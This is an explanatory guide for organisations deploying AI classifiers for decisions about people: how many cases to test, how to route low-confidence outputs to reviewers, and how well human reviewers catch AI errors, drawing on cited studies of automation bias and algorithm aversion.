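Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gives an example of two defensible answers to the same question of classification. In 2006, a member of the UK Parliament asked the Prime Minister to support women facing violence from their partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. Human coders filed the question under law and crime, but three of the eight setups of the same language model that Yorke tested chose social welfare.

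Dropping disputed cases from the test makes the software look better than it is, because those cases will still arrive after deployment. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without any label changing.

Software cannot supply the right answers either. On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but agreement between setups of one model is weak evidence that a label is right, because the setups tend to share errors. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tool that attacks a customer's application to generate test cases and then uses a GPT-4o model to label them. Such tools may find problems quickly, but the same caution applies, so people still have to check the labels.

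### How many cases are enough

Suppose the labellers check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the errors. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The deployer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

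Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If *n* cases contain no error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, which also works for smaller samples. It is the error rate *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

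(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases checked, none wrong | Upper bound from 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | not reliable | 18.1% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Microsoft suggests that customers can start with 50 items per category. That is a sensible first check and may well expose a serious fault. But even if the software gets all 50 right, it could still be wrong on nearly 6% of such cases.

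The rule applies only when there are no errors. One error in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. The cases must also be independent and a random sample of those the software will process. Three hundred posts from three arguments on one evening contain much less information than 300 posts from a whole year.

Each group that might have a different error rate needs its own sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, applies the same rule separately to age and gender groups. Suppose a university finds no errors in 300 marked scripts, 15 of them by students with dyslexia. The result supports an error rate below about 1% for the students as a whole, but only below about 18% for those with dyslexia. To support the 1% limit for both groups, the university needs about 300 scripts from each.

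Which groups to compare depends on the task. A platform might compare languages and dialects, a university might compare disabled and non-disabled students, and a service for older people might compare age bands. Some groups are too small for this kind of test. If only 40 blind people apply for a service each year, no sample can establish a 1% error rate in time to be useful, so the deployer would do better to have a person decide all of those cases.

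False negatives are hard to measure when violations are rare. If 0.5% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 300 will contain one or two violations on average, too few to estimate how many the software misses. Finding 300 violations by random sampling would mean reading about 60,000 posts. Deployers can reduce the work by sampling some kinds of case more heavily and then weighting the results by each kind's real share. Yorke did this with 21 policy topics, taking 60 questions from most topics, even though the largest topic accounted for 17.4% of all questions and the smallest for less than 1%.

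### Deciding in advance what would stop deployment

The deployer should write down which test results would be unacceptable before anyone sees the figures, because almost any result can seem good enough once a team has bought the software and announced a launch date. A university might decide not to use a marking tool if it wrongly fails more than 1% of passing scripts, or if the upper bound on that error rate exceeds 2% for any tested group.

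Official documents leave most of these numbers to the organisation. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing but seldom set a measure or a pass mark. The EU AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems to use metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. In an example standard from a UK government testing framework, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Almost one output in five could then be unacceptable, which might be good enough for first drafts of summaries but hardly for refusals of exam adjustments.

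A standard can also be too strict for its sample size. A tool that is wrong on 0.5% of cases meets the 1% target, but a university that requires no errors in a sample of 300 will reject it about 78% of the time. The university can fix this by planning a larger sample and allowing a few errors.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, proposes choosing the confidence threshold on one set of labelled cases and testing it on another that nobody has used. If no threshold meets the error limit and keeps the number of reviews within staff capacity, the software does not qualify for automatic processing. The deployer must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors, because that would fit it to chance errors in one sample.

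### When the cases are rare

Software can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 0.5% of them break a rule. The classifier flags 90% of the posts that break a rule (its recall) and 1% of the harmless posts (its false positive rate).

- Of the 5,000 posts that break the rule, it flags 4,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 995,000 harmless posts, it flags 9,950.
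- It flags 14,450 posts in total, and 4,500 of those flags, or 31%, are right.

Suppose harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, and the software flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless posts. It will then flag more than twice as many harmless posts as violations. If the platform removes every flagged post automatically, more than two-thirds of the removals will be wrong.

Reviewing the 14,450 flags at two minutes each takes about 480 hours. If the posts arrive in a single day and a moderator can review for six hours, the platform needs about 80 moderators that day. If it can pay for only 300 hours, each flag gets about 75 seconds. The budget then determines the time per flag, and the platform should find out whether 75 seconds is enough before it commits to reviewing every flag.

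Reducing the false positive rate raises the share of correct flags far more than finding additional violations does. If the platform halves the false positive rate to 0.5%, the share rises from 31% to 47% and the review takes about 316 hours. If it raises recall to 95% instead, the share rises only to 32%.

The same arithmetic explains why a provider's test results may look much better than the results a deployer gets. If half the posts in a test set broke the rule, this classifier's flags would be right 99% of the time. Balanced test sets are convenient for comparing models, but they don't show how precise a classifier will be on a platform where violations are rare. Before accepting a precision figure, a deployer should ask what share of the test cases were violations.

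### What a confidence score can and cannot do

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that are correct. For example, about 90% of outputs that score near 0.90 should be correct. To check this, the deployer groups its labelled cases by score and counts the correct ones in each group. If 400 test outputs score between 0.85 and 0.95 and only 300 are correct, an output with a score of 0.90 has about a 75% chance of being correct.

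Developers can often correct a model's confidence scores with temperature scaling. They use labelled cases to choose a constant, then divide the model's raw scores by it before converting them into probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, this reduced every model's calibration error without changing any of the labels the models assigned. A deployer could then set a threshold of 0.90 with a better idea of how likely an output at that threshold was to be correct.

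For routing, wrong outputs need to have lower scores than right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that gave every post a score of 0.90 and was right on 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not help anyone find the wrong 10%. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so a platform that sends its 10,000 least confident outputs to moderators would send the same 10,000 with or without it. *Safety-Flag* found that review helped more with models whose confidence scores were better at separating wrong outputs from right ones.

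*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes software that classifies academic peer reviews as written by a person, written by AI or refined by AI, a task that resembles checking essays for misconduct. Its confidence scores ranked the predictions fairly well, averaging 0.91 for correct ones and 0.72 for wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.80, the software classified 79% of the reviews automatically and was right on 94.7% of those. Out of 1,000 reviews, a person would check 210, and about 42 of the rest would be wrongly labelled. That may be far too many if each wrong label could lead to an accusation.

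A threshold can also create work for little gain. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested software that looks for defects on industrial surfaces, using 270 samples and a threshold of 0.90. The threshold sent 237 samples (87.78%) to human review, including the only two the software got wrong. Both errors were among the 14 samples with scores below 0.60, so a much lower threshold would also have caught them, but the developers would have needed a fresh test before relying on it. The software made no errors on the 33 samples not sent to review, but the paper's two-sided 95% interval for its accuracy on them runs from 89.43% to 100%, so the true error rate among confident outputs could be above 10%.

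Errors with high confidence scores are the more serious problem. A score depends on the software's input and training, so it may be high even when the decisive fact is missing. The graffiti photograph scored 0.91 without its caption, so a platform that reviews only posts scoring below 0.90 would remove it before any moderator saw it. A model trained on biased past decisions can also repeat that bias with high scores.

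Language models add a further difficulty because developers can get a confidence score from them in several ways. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, read the probability it assigned to the label, or run it several times and count how often the answer changes. *Safety-Flag* calls stated confidence a coarse self-report. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no single measure is reliable everywhere and that repeated runs are expensive for a busy platform. It proposes training a separate classifier on several signals to predict when a moderation model will be wrong. This classifier needs labelled errors to learn from and can miss kinds of error that nobody labelled.

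### Comparing the routing rules

The table applies five routing rules to the million posts. The third column gives the most errors that perfect reviewers could correct. For the low-confidence rule, suppose that 10,450 flags score below 0.90 and that 8,950 of them are wrong. Suppose also that the platform automatically removes the posts with the other 4,000 flags, 1,000 of which are wrong.

| What people review | Work at two minutes each | Errors they could correct | Errors that remain |
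|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 1,000,000 posts, 33,300 hours | All 9,950 wrong flags and 500 misses | None |
| Every adverse output | 14,450 posts, 480 hours | 9,950 wrong flags | 500 misses |
| Low-confidence flags only | 10,450 posts, 350 hours | 8,950 wrong flags | 1,000 wrong flags and 500 misses |
| A random 1% of all posts | 10,000 posts, 330 hours | About 100 wrong flags and 5 misses | About 99% of all errors |
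| Every adverse output and 5,000 random unflagged posts | 19,450 posts, 650 hours | 9,950 wrong flags and 2 or 3 misses | Nearly 500 misses |

Reviewing every output is impossible for this platform but feasible for a university with 60 requests for exam adjustments. It is also the only rule that involves a person in every case, which some laws and provider terms require.

Reviewing every adverse output, including partial grants of support, protects the people whom a wrong decision would hurt most directly. The rule works poorly for web pages, because staff who look only at the faults a checker reports would never find a useless map description that it missed. For an important form, a person needs to examine the pages that the checker passed.

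In this example, reviewing only the low-confidence flags saves about 130 hours compared with reviewing all of them, but could leave up to 1,000 wrongful removals that no moderator saw. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which the software accepts the items with the highest scores, rejects those with the lowest and sends the rest to people. The developer can then plot performance against the number of reviews and choose a point on the curve. But the paper's curve for a real record-matching system assumes that the scores are calibrated. If a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of only 75%, the deployer will get worse results than the curve shows.

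Checking a random sample corrects few errors and, on the ICO's view of spot checks, leaves the unread decisions solely automated. It is useful because errors the system made with high confidence are as likely to be selected as any others. *AI Assurance* (2026), which sets out a testing strategy for businesses, recommends that people both review low-confidence outputs before anyone acts on them and periodically review a sample of all outputs, regardless of confidence score.

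Estimates from a random sample of unflagged posts can be rough. If moderators find three missed violations among 5,000 sampled posts, the best estimate is about 590 misses in total, but the result is also compatible with 1,500. The platform can find more misses by reading posts that scored just below the threshold. It should keep those posts separate from the random sample, because including them would make the estimate of the overall miss rate too high.

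For most decisions about people, a reasonable starting point is to have a person check every adverse output and a random sample of the rest. A deployer should add low-confidence approvals if its test shows that the confidence scores are good at separating wrong outputs from correct ones. However, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists as open questions when to involve a person, which cases to prioritise and who should review them.

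### How the setup changes the queue

Yorke's November 2026 paper shows how much a routing rule can depend on technical choices that seem minor. She used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. She tested eight setups, varying such things as whether the prompt included examples, mentioned the historical period or asked for reasoning before the answer.

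Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the setups, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. If these had been decisions about people, about a quarter of the results could have depended on the choice of setup, and someone looking only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to examine that choice.

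Yorke then applied one routing rule to every setup, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The main setup and the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning behaved very differently:

| | Main setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on outputs not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |

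With the main setup, the rule found many of the doubtful labels, but about 126 labels that differed from the human coding would still have gone unreviewed. With step-by-step reasoning, reviewers would have received only 11 questions, and about 370 such labels would have gone unreviewed. An organisation could truthfully describe either setup as "staff review uncertain outputs".

Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the score. She took the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one point in the model's output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could fall before its final answer. The result therefore shows that a deployer has to test the whole procedure, including how the score is extracted, but not that reasoning makes models overconfident. The experiment covered only one task and one model. Because the routing was hypothetical and Yorke did not observe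 any reviewers, it also cannot show how many of the flagged errors people would have corrected.

### A simulation of AI flags for benefit errors

The other November 2026 paper, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), compares having people review cases that are likely to contain an error with having them review specific errors that software has flagged. It simulates checks on food assistance in the United States. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of these benefits if their payment errors, counting overpayments and underpayments, reach 6% of the total. States can reduce these errors by having an experienced colleague check a case before they pay.

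Chohlas-Wood used real audit records from 48 states and the District of Columbia, but simulated the review. He compared three methods:

- **Risk scores:** a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of each, such as income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
- **AI flags:** an imagined language model compares the documents, the data entered and the calculation, and flags particular discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are right. Each flag takes 5 minutes to check, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check.
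- **Combination:** reviewers check the flags first, beginning with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 below the threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the median jurisdiction where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination. AI flags alone did worst because the hypothetical tool could not flag anything that left no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

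The factor of seven depends heavily on the assumptions. Under those assumptions, reviewers spend about 8 minutes checking flags for each error they correct. If one in five of the parts they search without flags contains an error, correcting one takes 100 minutes. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions each time. Risk scores cost 2.8 times as much as the combination when ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, and 4.2 times as much when checking a flag took 10 minutes.

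The simulation used no real AI tool or reviewers. Its simulated reviewers spend five minutes on each false flag and then dismiss it, so they never turn a correct benefit into a wrong one. Real reviewers might make that mistake, and might also request unnecessary documents and delay someone's food assistance. The costs exclude developing the tool and connecting it to existing systems.

The results still suggest trying flags that point to the conflicting page for other requests, such as those for disability support. These flags may save more time than a score that only marks the file as risky. But they can also lead reviewers to search less of the file. In the main simulation, reviewers looked no further in a case once they had checked its flags, which helps explain why the combination failed in the District of Columbia. When Chohlas-Wood also had them search the unflagged parts of those cases,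 all 27 jurisdictions fell below the threshold, usually at a higher cost.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the software, instructions and cases that the deployer tested. The following changes call for a new test:

- **A new model version.** The provider may replace the model behind a name without any action by the deployer. Where possible, the deployer should use a fixed, dated version.
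- **A new prompt or setting.** In Yorke's experiment, asking for reasoning first coincided with a fall in the review queue from 36.0% to 0.9% of outputs, although accuracy barely changed.
- **A new rule.** If a platform changes its definition of harassment or a university changes its grading scheme, some of the old right answers become wrong, and people have to label those cases again.
- **A new population.** A tool tested on home students may make different errors on the work of students writing in a second language. A change in how common violations are also changes the share of correct flags. If violations rose from 0.5% to 5% of posts in the earlier example, that share would rise from 31% to 83%.
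- **A new type of content.** Examples are short videos on a platform that used to have only text, scanned letters in place of typed forms, and new slang.

Sometimes a forum has to change its software because the provider is closing the service. Many publishers and researchers used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stop working after 31 December 2026, with no direct support for moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents how far researchers had come to depend on this one proprietary tool. A score of 0.80 from a new service may not mean what 0.80 meant before, so a forum that switches has to choose its thresholds again using labelled posts.

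Reusing the old test set makes a new version easier to test. The deployer can run both versions on the same cases and look closely at those where the output changed, since many individual outputs may change even if overall accuracy does not. It should also run the old version twice to see how much its outputs vary between runs. When Yorke repeated her main setup five times without changing anything, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, so a difference of that size between versions may be ordinary variation.

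The deployer should still use a fresh random sample to decide whether the new version passes, because the team has already adjusted its prompts and thresholds to the old cases. The deployer should record the version, the setup, the cases and any exclusions, the results for each group and the rule for routing outputs to reviewers. This test measures only the software, so the deployer also has to measure, separately and repeatedly, whether its reviewers catch the errors that reach them.

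## How well people catch wrong AI outputs

Most studies of how often reviewers miss wrong outputs are experiments in which the researchers control what the software recommends. Participants catch some errors, accept others and overturn some correct outputs. The proportions vary so much from task to task that no single figure describes how well people check AI outputs.

### Automation bias and its opposite

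Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises the research on automation bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a moderator removes a photograph of graffiti because a classifier wrongly labelled it hate speech. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag, as when an accessibility tester checks only the faults listed by a tool and doesn't notice that a map's description is just the word "map".

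*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct outputs. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to follow software. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often cause this reluctance, so a moderator who has released dozens of wrongly flagged posts in a morning may release the next flagged post too quickly.

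Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on both tendencies. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and *r* the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

Human review reduces the number of errors only if the software's error rate, *e*, is greater than *r*/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and *r* is the share of right outputs they make wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong outputs and make 5% of right ones wrong. The break-even error rate is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. If the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers leave 40 of those errors and add 45 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If a better version is wrong on only 30 cases, the same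 reviewers leave 12 errors and add about 48, so the total doubles from 30 to about 60.

The formula treats every error as equally bad. A deployer that considers, for example, missed violations much worse than wrongful removals, or the reverse, has to weight the two kinds of error before applying the formula.

### Spotting errors without seeing the software's answer

Reviewers miss some errors because they are hard to see, even if the reviewers don't know the software's result. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured this with face recognition software, which compares two photographs, scores their similarity and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match is a reported match between photographs of two different people.

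The researchers showed pairs of photographs from four commercial algorithms to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, of which nine were false matches and three were true matches. Volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes.

The false matches came from three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, the algorithm would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At the strictest, it would wrongly match between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest level and 21% of those from the strictest. They therefore caught about 80% at the strictest level, compared with more than 90% at the loosest. (The paper's discussion says that detection fell by more than half, but in its results it was the miss rate that more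 than doubled.)

A strict threshold removes the errors that are easy to spot and leaves false matches between the people who look most alike, but there are fewer errors overall. Out of 10 million comparisons between different people, the algorithm would produce about 9,000 false matches in the loosest band and 90 in the strictest. At the volunteers' miss rates, reviewers would miss about 765 of the 9,000 and about 19 of the 90. A deployer that tightens its threshold should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors, even if they are working as well as before.

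The volunteers caught 79% of the false matches but also rejected a third of the true ones. By the break-even formula, reviewers like these would reduce the total number of errors only if the system were so poor that more than about 30% of the matches it sent them were false.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar false matches in each band and the least similar true matches above the strictest threshold. They also counted "I am not sure" as a judgement that the people were different, and the nine-to-three mix may have led volunteers to expect different people. But the photographs were all of good quality, and photographs in real use often are not.

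The volunteers' miss rates also differed almost twofold between the four algorithms, even though the algorithms had comparable accuracy. Two essay-marking tools that are each wrong on 5% of scripts could differ in the same way if one tool's errors are absurd marks that any lecturer would notice and the other's are plausible marks ten points too high. Anyone choosing between tools should therefore compare the errors that remain after review.

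### When reviewers see biased advice

The volunteers in the face study never saw the algorithm's decision, so their mistakes were not automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people screening résumés do see a recommendation. They analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

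The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control how strongly these favoured one group. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| AI recommendation | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
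| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people followed an AI's moderate hiring bias almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of the most extreme bias. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concluded that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

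Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. They were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

Because the main candidates were about equally good, the experiment measured the recommendation's influence on participants, not their accuracy. Participants could follow the recommendation to break a tie with no downside, so the figures do not show that people would accept a clearly unsuitable candidate 90% of the time. They do suggest that software can determine the outcome of borderline cases, such as two requests for exam adjustments with similar medical evidence, even though an officer makes each decision.

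Professionals followed advice much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed.

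One group of professionals chose between applicants without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The professionals chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in grades was large. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs to the same extent.

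Even the AI's weak influence changed the outcomes. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. With the fair AI, German professionals still preferred Germans and Italian professionals still preferred Italians.

In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when it was discriminatory. The researchers describe their result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That label fits the low rate of agreement, but it can mislead deployers, because reviewers who reject much of the AI's advice may still pass on the bias in the advice they accept.

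### When people overrule good advice

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them true. For each account, a slider showed an AI's verdict of truthful or deceptive and its level of confidence. Participants then gave their own judgment on another slider. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers told some participants it was 89% accurate and others 54%.

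The study measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is not the percentage of correct answers.

| | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Less accurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

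People did much worse than the good AI whose advice they saw, and not significantly better than the poor one. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which software alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust it.

On a 100-point scale, participants moved the AI's "deceptive" judgements an average of 19 points towards truthful, but its "truthful" judgements only 5 points towards deceptive. They made larger changes when the AI was more confident, but only to "deceptive" judgements. The scale may explain some of this, because a judgement at the far end of a slider can move in only one direction, but that would affect both kinds of judgement.

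This matters for misconduct cases, where a lecturer reviews work that software has flagged as possible cheating. Reluctance to accuse lowers the AUC, but some reluctance may be desirable if a false accusation is much worse than a missed case of cheating. However, participants became more sceptical as the AI's confidence rose, even though high confidence is normally a reason to take an accusation more seriously.

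### Do people and software do better together?

According to MIT Sloan, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small.

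Combining people with AI tended to help when people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short in decision-making but showed more promise in creative work. Moderating content, deciding on requests for support and marking are all decision-making tasks.

Comparing a person assisted by AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding test. A moderator with a classifier may be more accurate than a moderator alone but less accurate than the classifier alone. If the law or a contract requires a person to decide, the comparison with an unassisted person may be more useful. A deployer that is free to choose should compare the software alone, the software with reviewers, and people alone.

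Loconte and colleagues' later result fits the pattern, since people lowered the performance of a lie-detection AI that was far better than they were. Unaided people detect lies at about chance level, so they knew little that could improve the AI's judgements. A lecturer marking essays in her own subject, or a screen reader user testing a form, may know much more than the software does. The meta-analysis gives most reason to expect a gain in cases like these.

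### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most common suggestion, but their results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. An accessibility checker that points to an unlabelled box lets a tester confirm the fault in seconds, but a paragraph justifying an essay mark may only make the mark sound reasonable, since the lecturer still has to read the essay to check it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory AI still influenced them.

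The evidence that **warnings** help is weak. Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and those who used the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. The two groups followed the AI's advice equally, so the warning was clearly not enough. The experiment cannot show whether it had some effect, because no group used the generic AI without a warning.

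Information about accuracy had more effect in the deception study, where people stayed closer to the AI's judgments when they believed it was right 89% of the time. They adjusted its accusations by 17 points on average, compared with 22 points for the less accurate AI, which was barely better than chance. That difference is modest given how far apart the two systems were in accuracy. Telling reviewers the software's error rate is therefore worthwhile, but it will not by itself make them trust the software to the right degree.

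The effect of training seems to depend on what it teaches. Employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues' participants who took one before screening résumés chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so this possible benefit needs further testing.

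Teaching people what to look at is more promising. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people compared unfamiliar faces more accurately when told to concentrate on particular features. They expect trained examiners to catch more than their volunteers did, but did not test any examiners. Loconte and colleagues say that police experience does not significantly improve accuracy in lie detection, but that structured methods can raise it to about 70%. This suggests that university lecturers need practice with the kinds of answer the marking software gets wrong more than they need a general talk about bias.

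**Judging before seeing the output** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A lecturer who first sees that the software gave an essay 71 may look for reasons to agree, but if she has already given it 58, she has to explain the difference. The method cannot help with errors that reviewers cannot see, and the face study shows that these can be common even when people judge independently. It also removes most of the time saved, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case.

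The effect of **more time** is harder to assess because none of the experiments described here compared shorter and longer reviews of the same cases. Participants in the résumé study had four minutes for five résumés, and those in the deception study took an average of 49 seconds per account. The volunteers comparing faces had no time limit and still missed a fifth of the hardest false matches. Reviewers can have too little time to check an output properly, but extra time will not give them knowledge they lack.

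The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Many review screens create this difference in effort by requiring one click to approve an output but a form to reject it. Deployers can easily remove it by making approval and rejection take the same effort.

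In the same experiment, people who were more favourable towards AI corrected fewer errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies of people checking AI answers, emphasises how hard it is to help judges who know that a system is usually but not always right. People reviewing a reasonably good tool are normally in this position.

Of these remedies, the clearest support is for having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's output and making it easy for them to disagree with it. Explanations help if they make the output quicker to check.

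### How far laboratory results apply to daily work

Many experiments use people who have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and asked them to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies that tested experts on a task from their own work, which included all four studies that found no evidence of automation bias.

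The thirteen studies give some reason to expect an experienced moderator to be less likely than an online volunteer to accept a wrong AI output. But they are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in more than their participants. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were also more independent than the people screening résumés, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, so profession may not be the reason.

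Reviewers face problems in daily work that they would not face in a short experiment. A volunteer compares 12 pairs of faces in ten minutes, while a moderator may judge hundreds of posts in a shift. Nine of the volunteer's 12 pairs were errors, but a lecturer checking good marking software may read 50 correct marks before she reaches a wrong one, and by then she may have stopped expecting it. Reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, a pressure largely absent from laboratory tasks.

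People at work can also decide how much to check an AI's output, or whether to look at it at all. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at work, describes how they decide for each job whether to consult the AI's recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how hard it seems to fill. An experiment that shows everyone the advice doesn't measure that choice.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they check the work of AI agents that write code. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing an automated test as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. But these developers were experienced and understood the technology, and they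 still developed shortcuts. An officer handling requests for exam adjustments might similarly treat a valid doctor's letter as proof that the whole recommendation is right.

These differences could make daily review better or worse than the experiments suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. None of the experiments described in this section used content moderators, accessibility testers or examiners, so a catch rate of 80% measured on faces is not a sound basis for a deployer's plans for reviewing essays.

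### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

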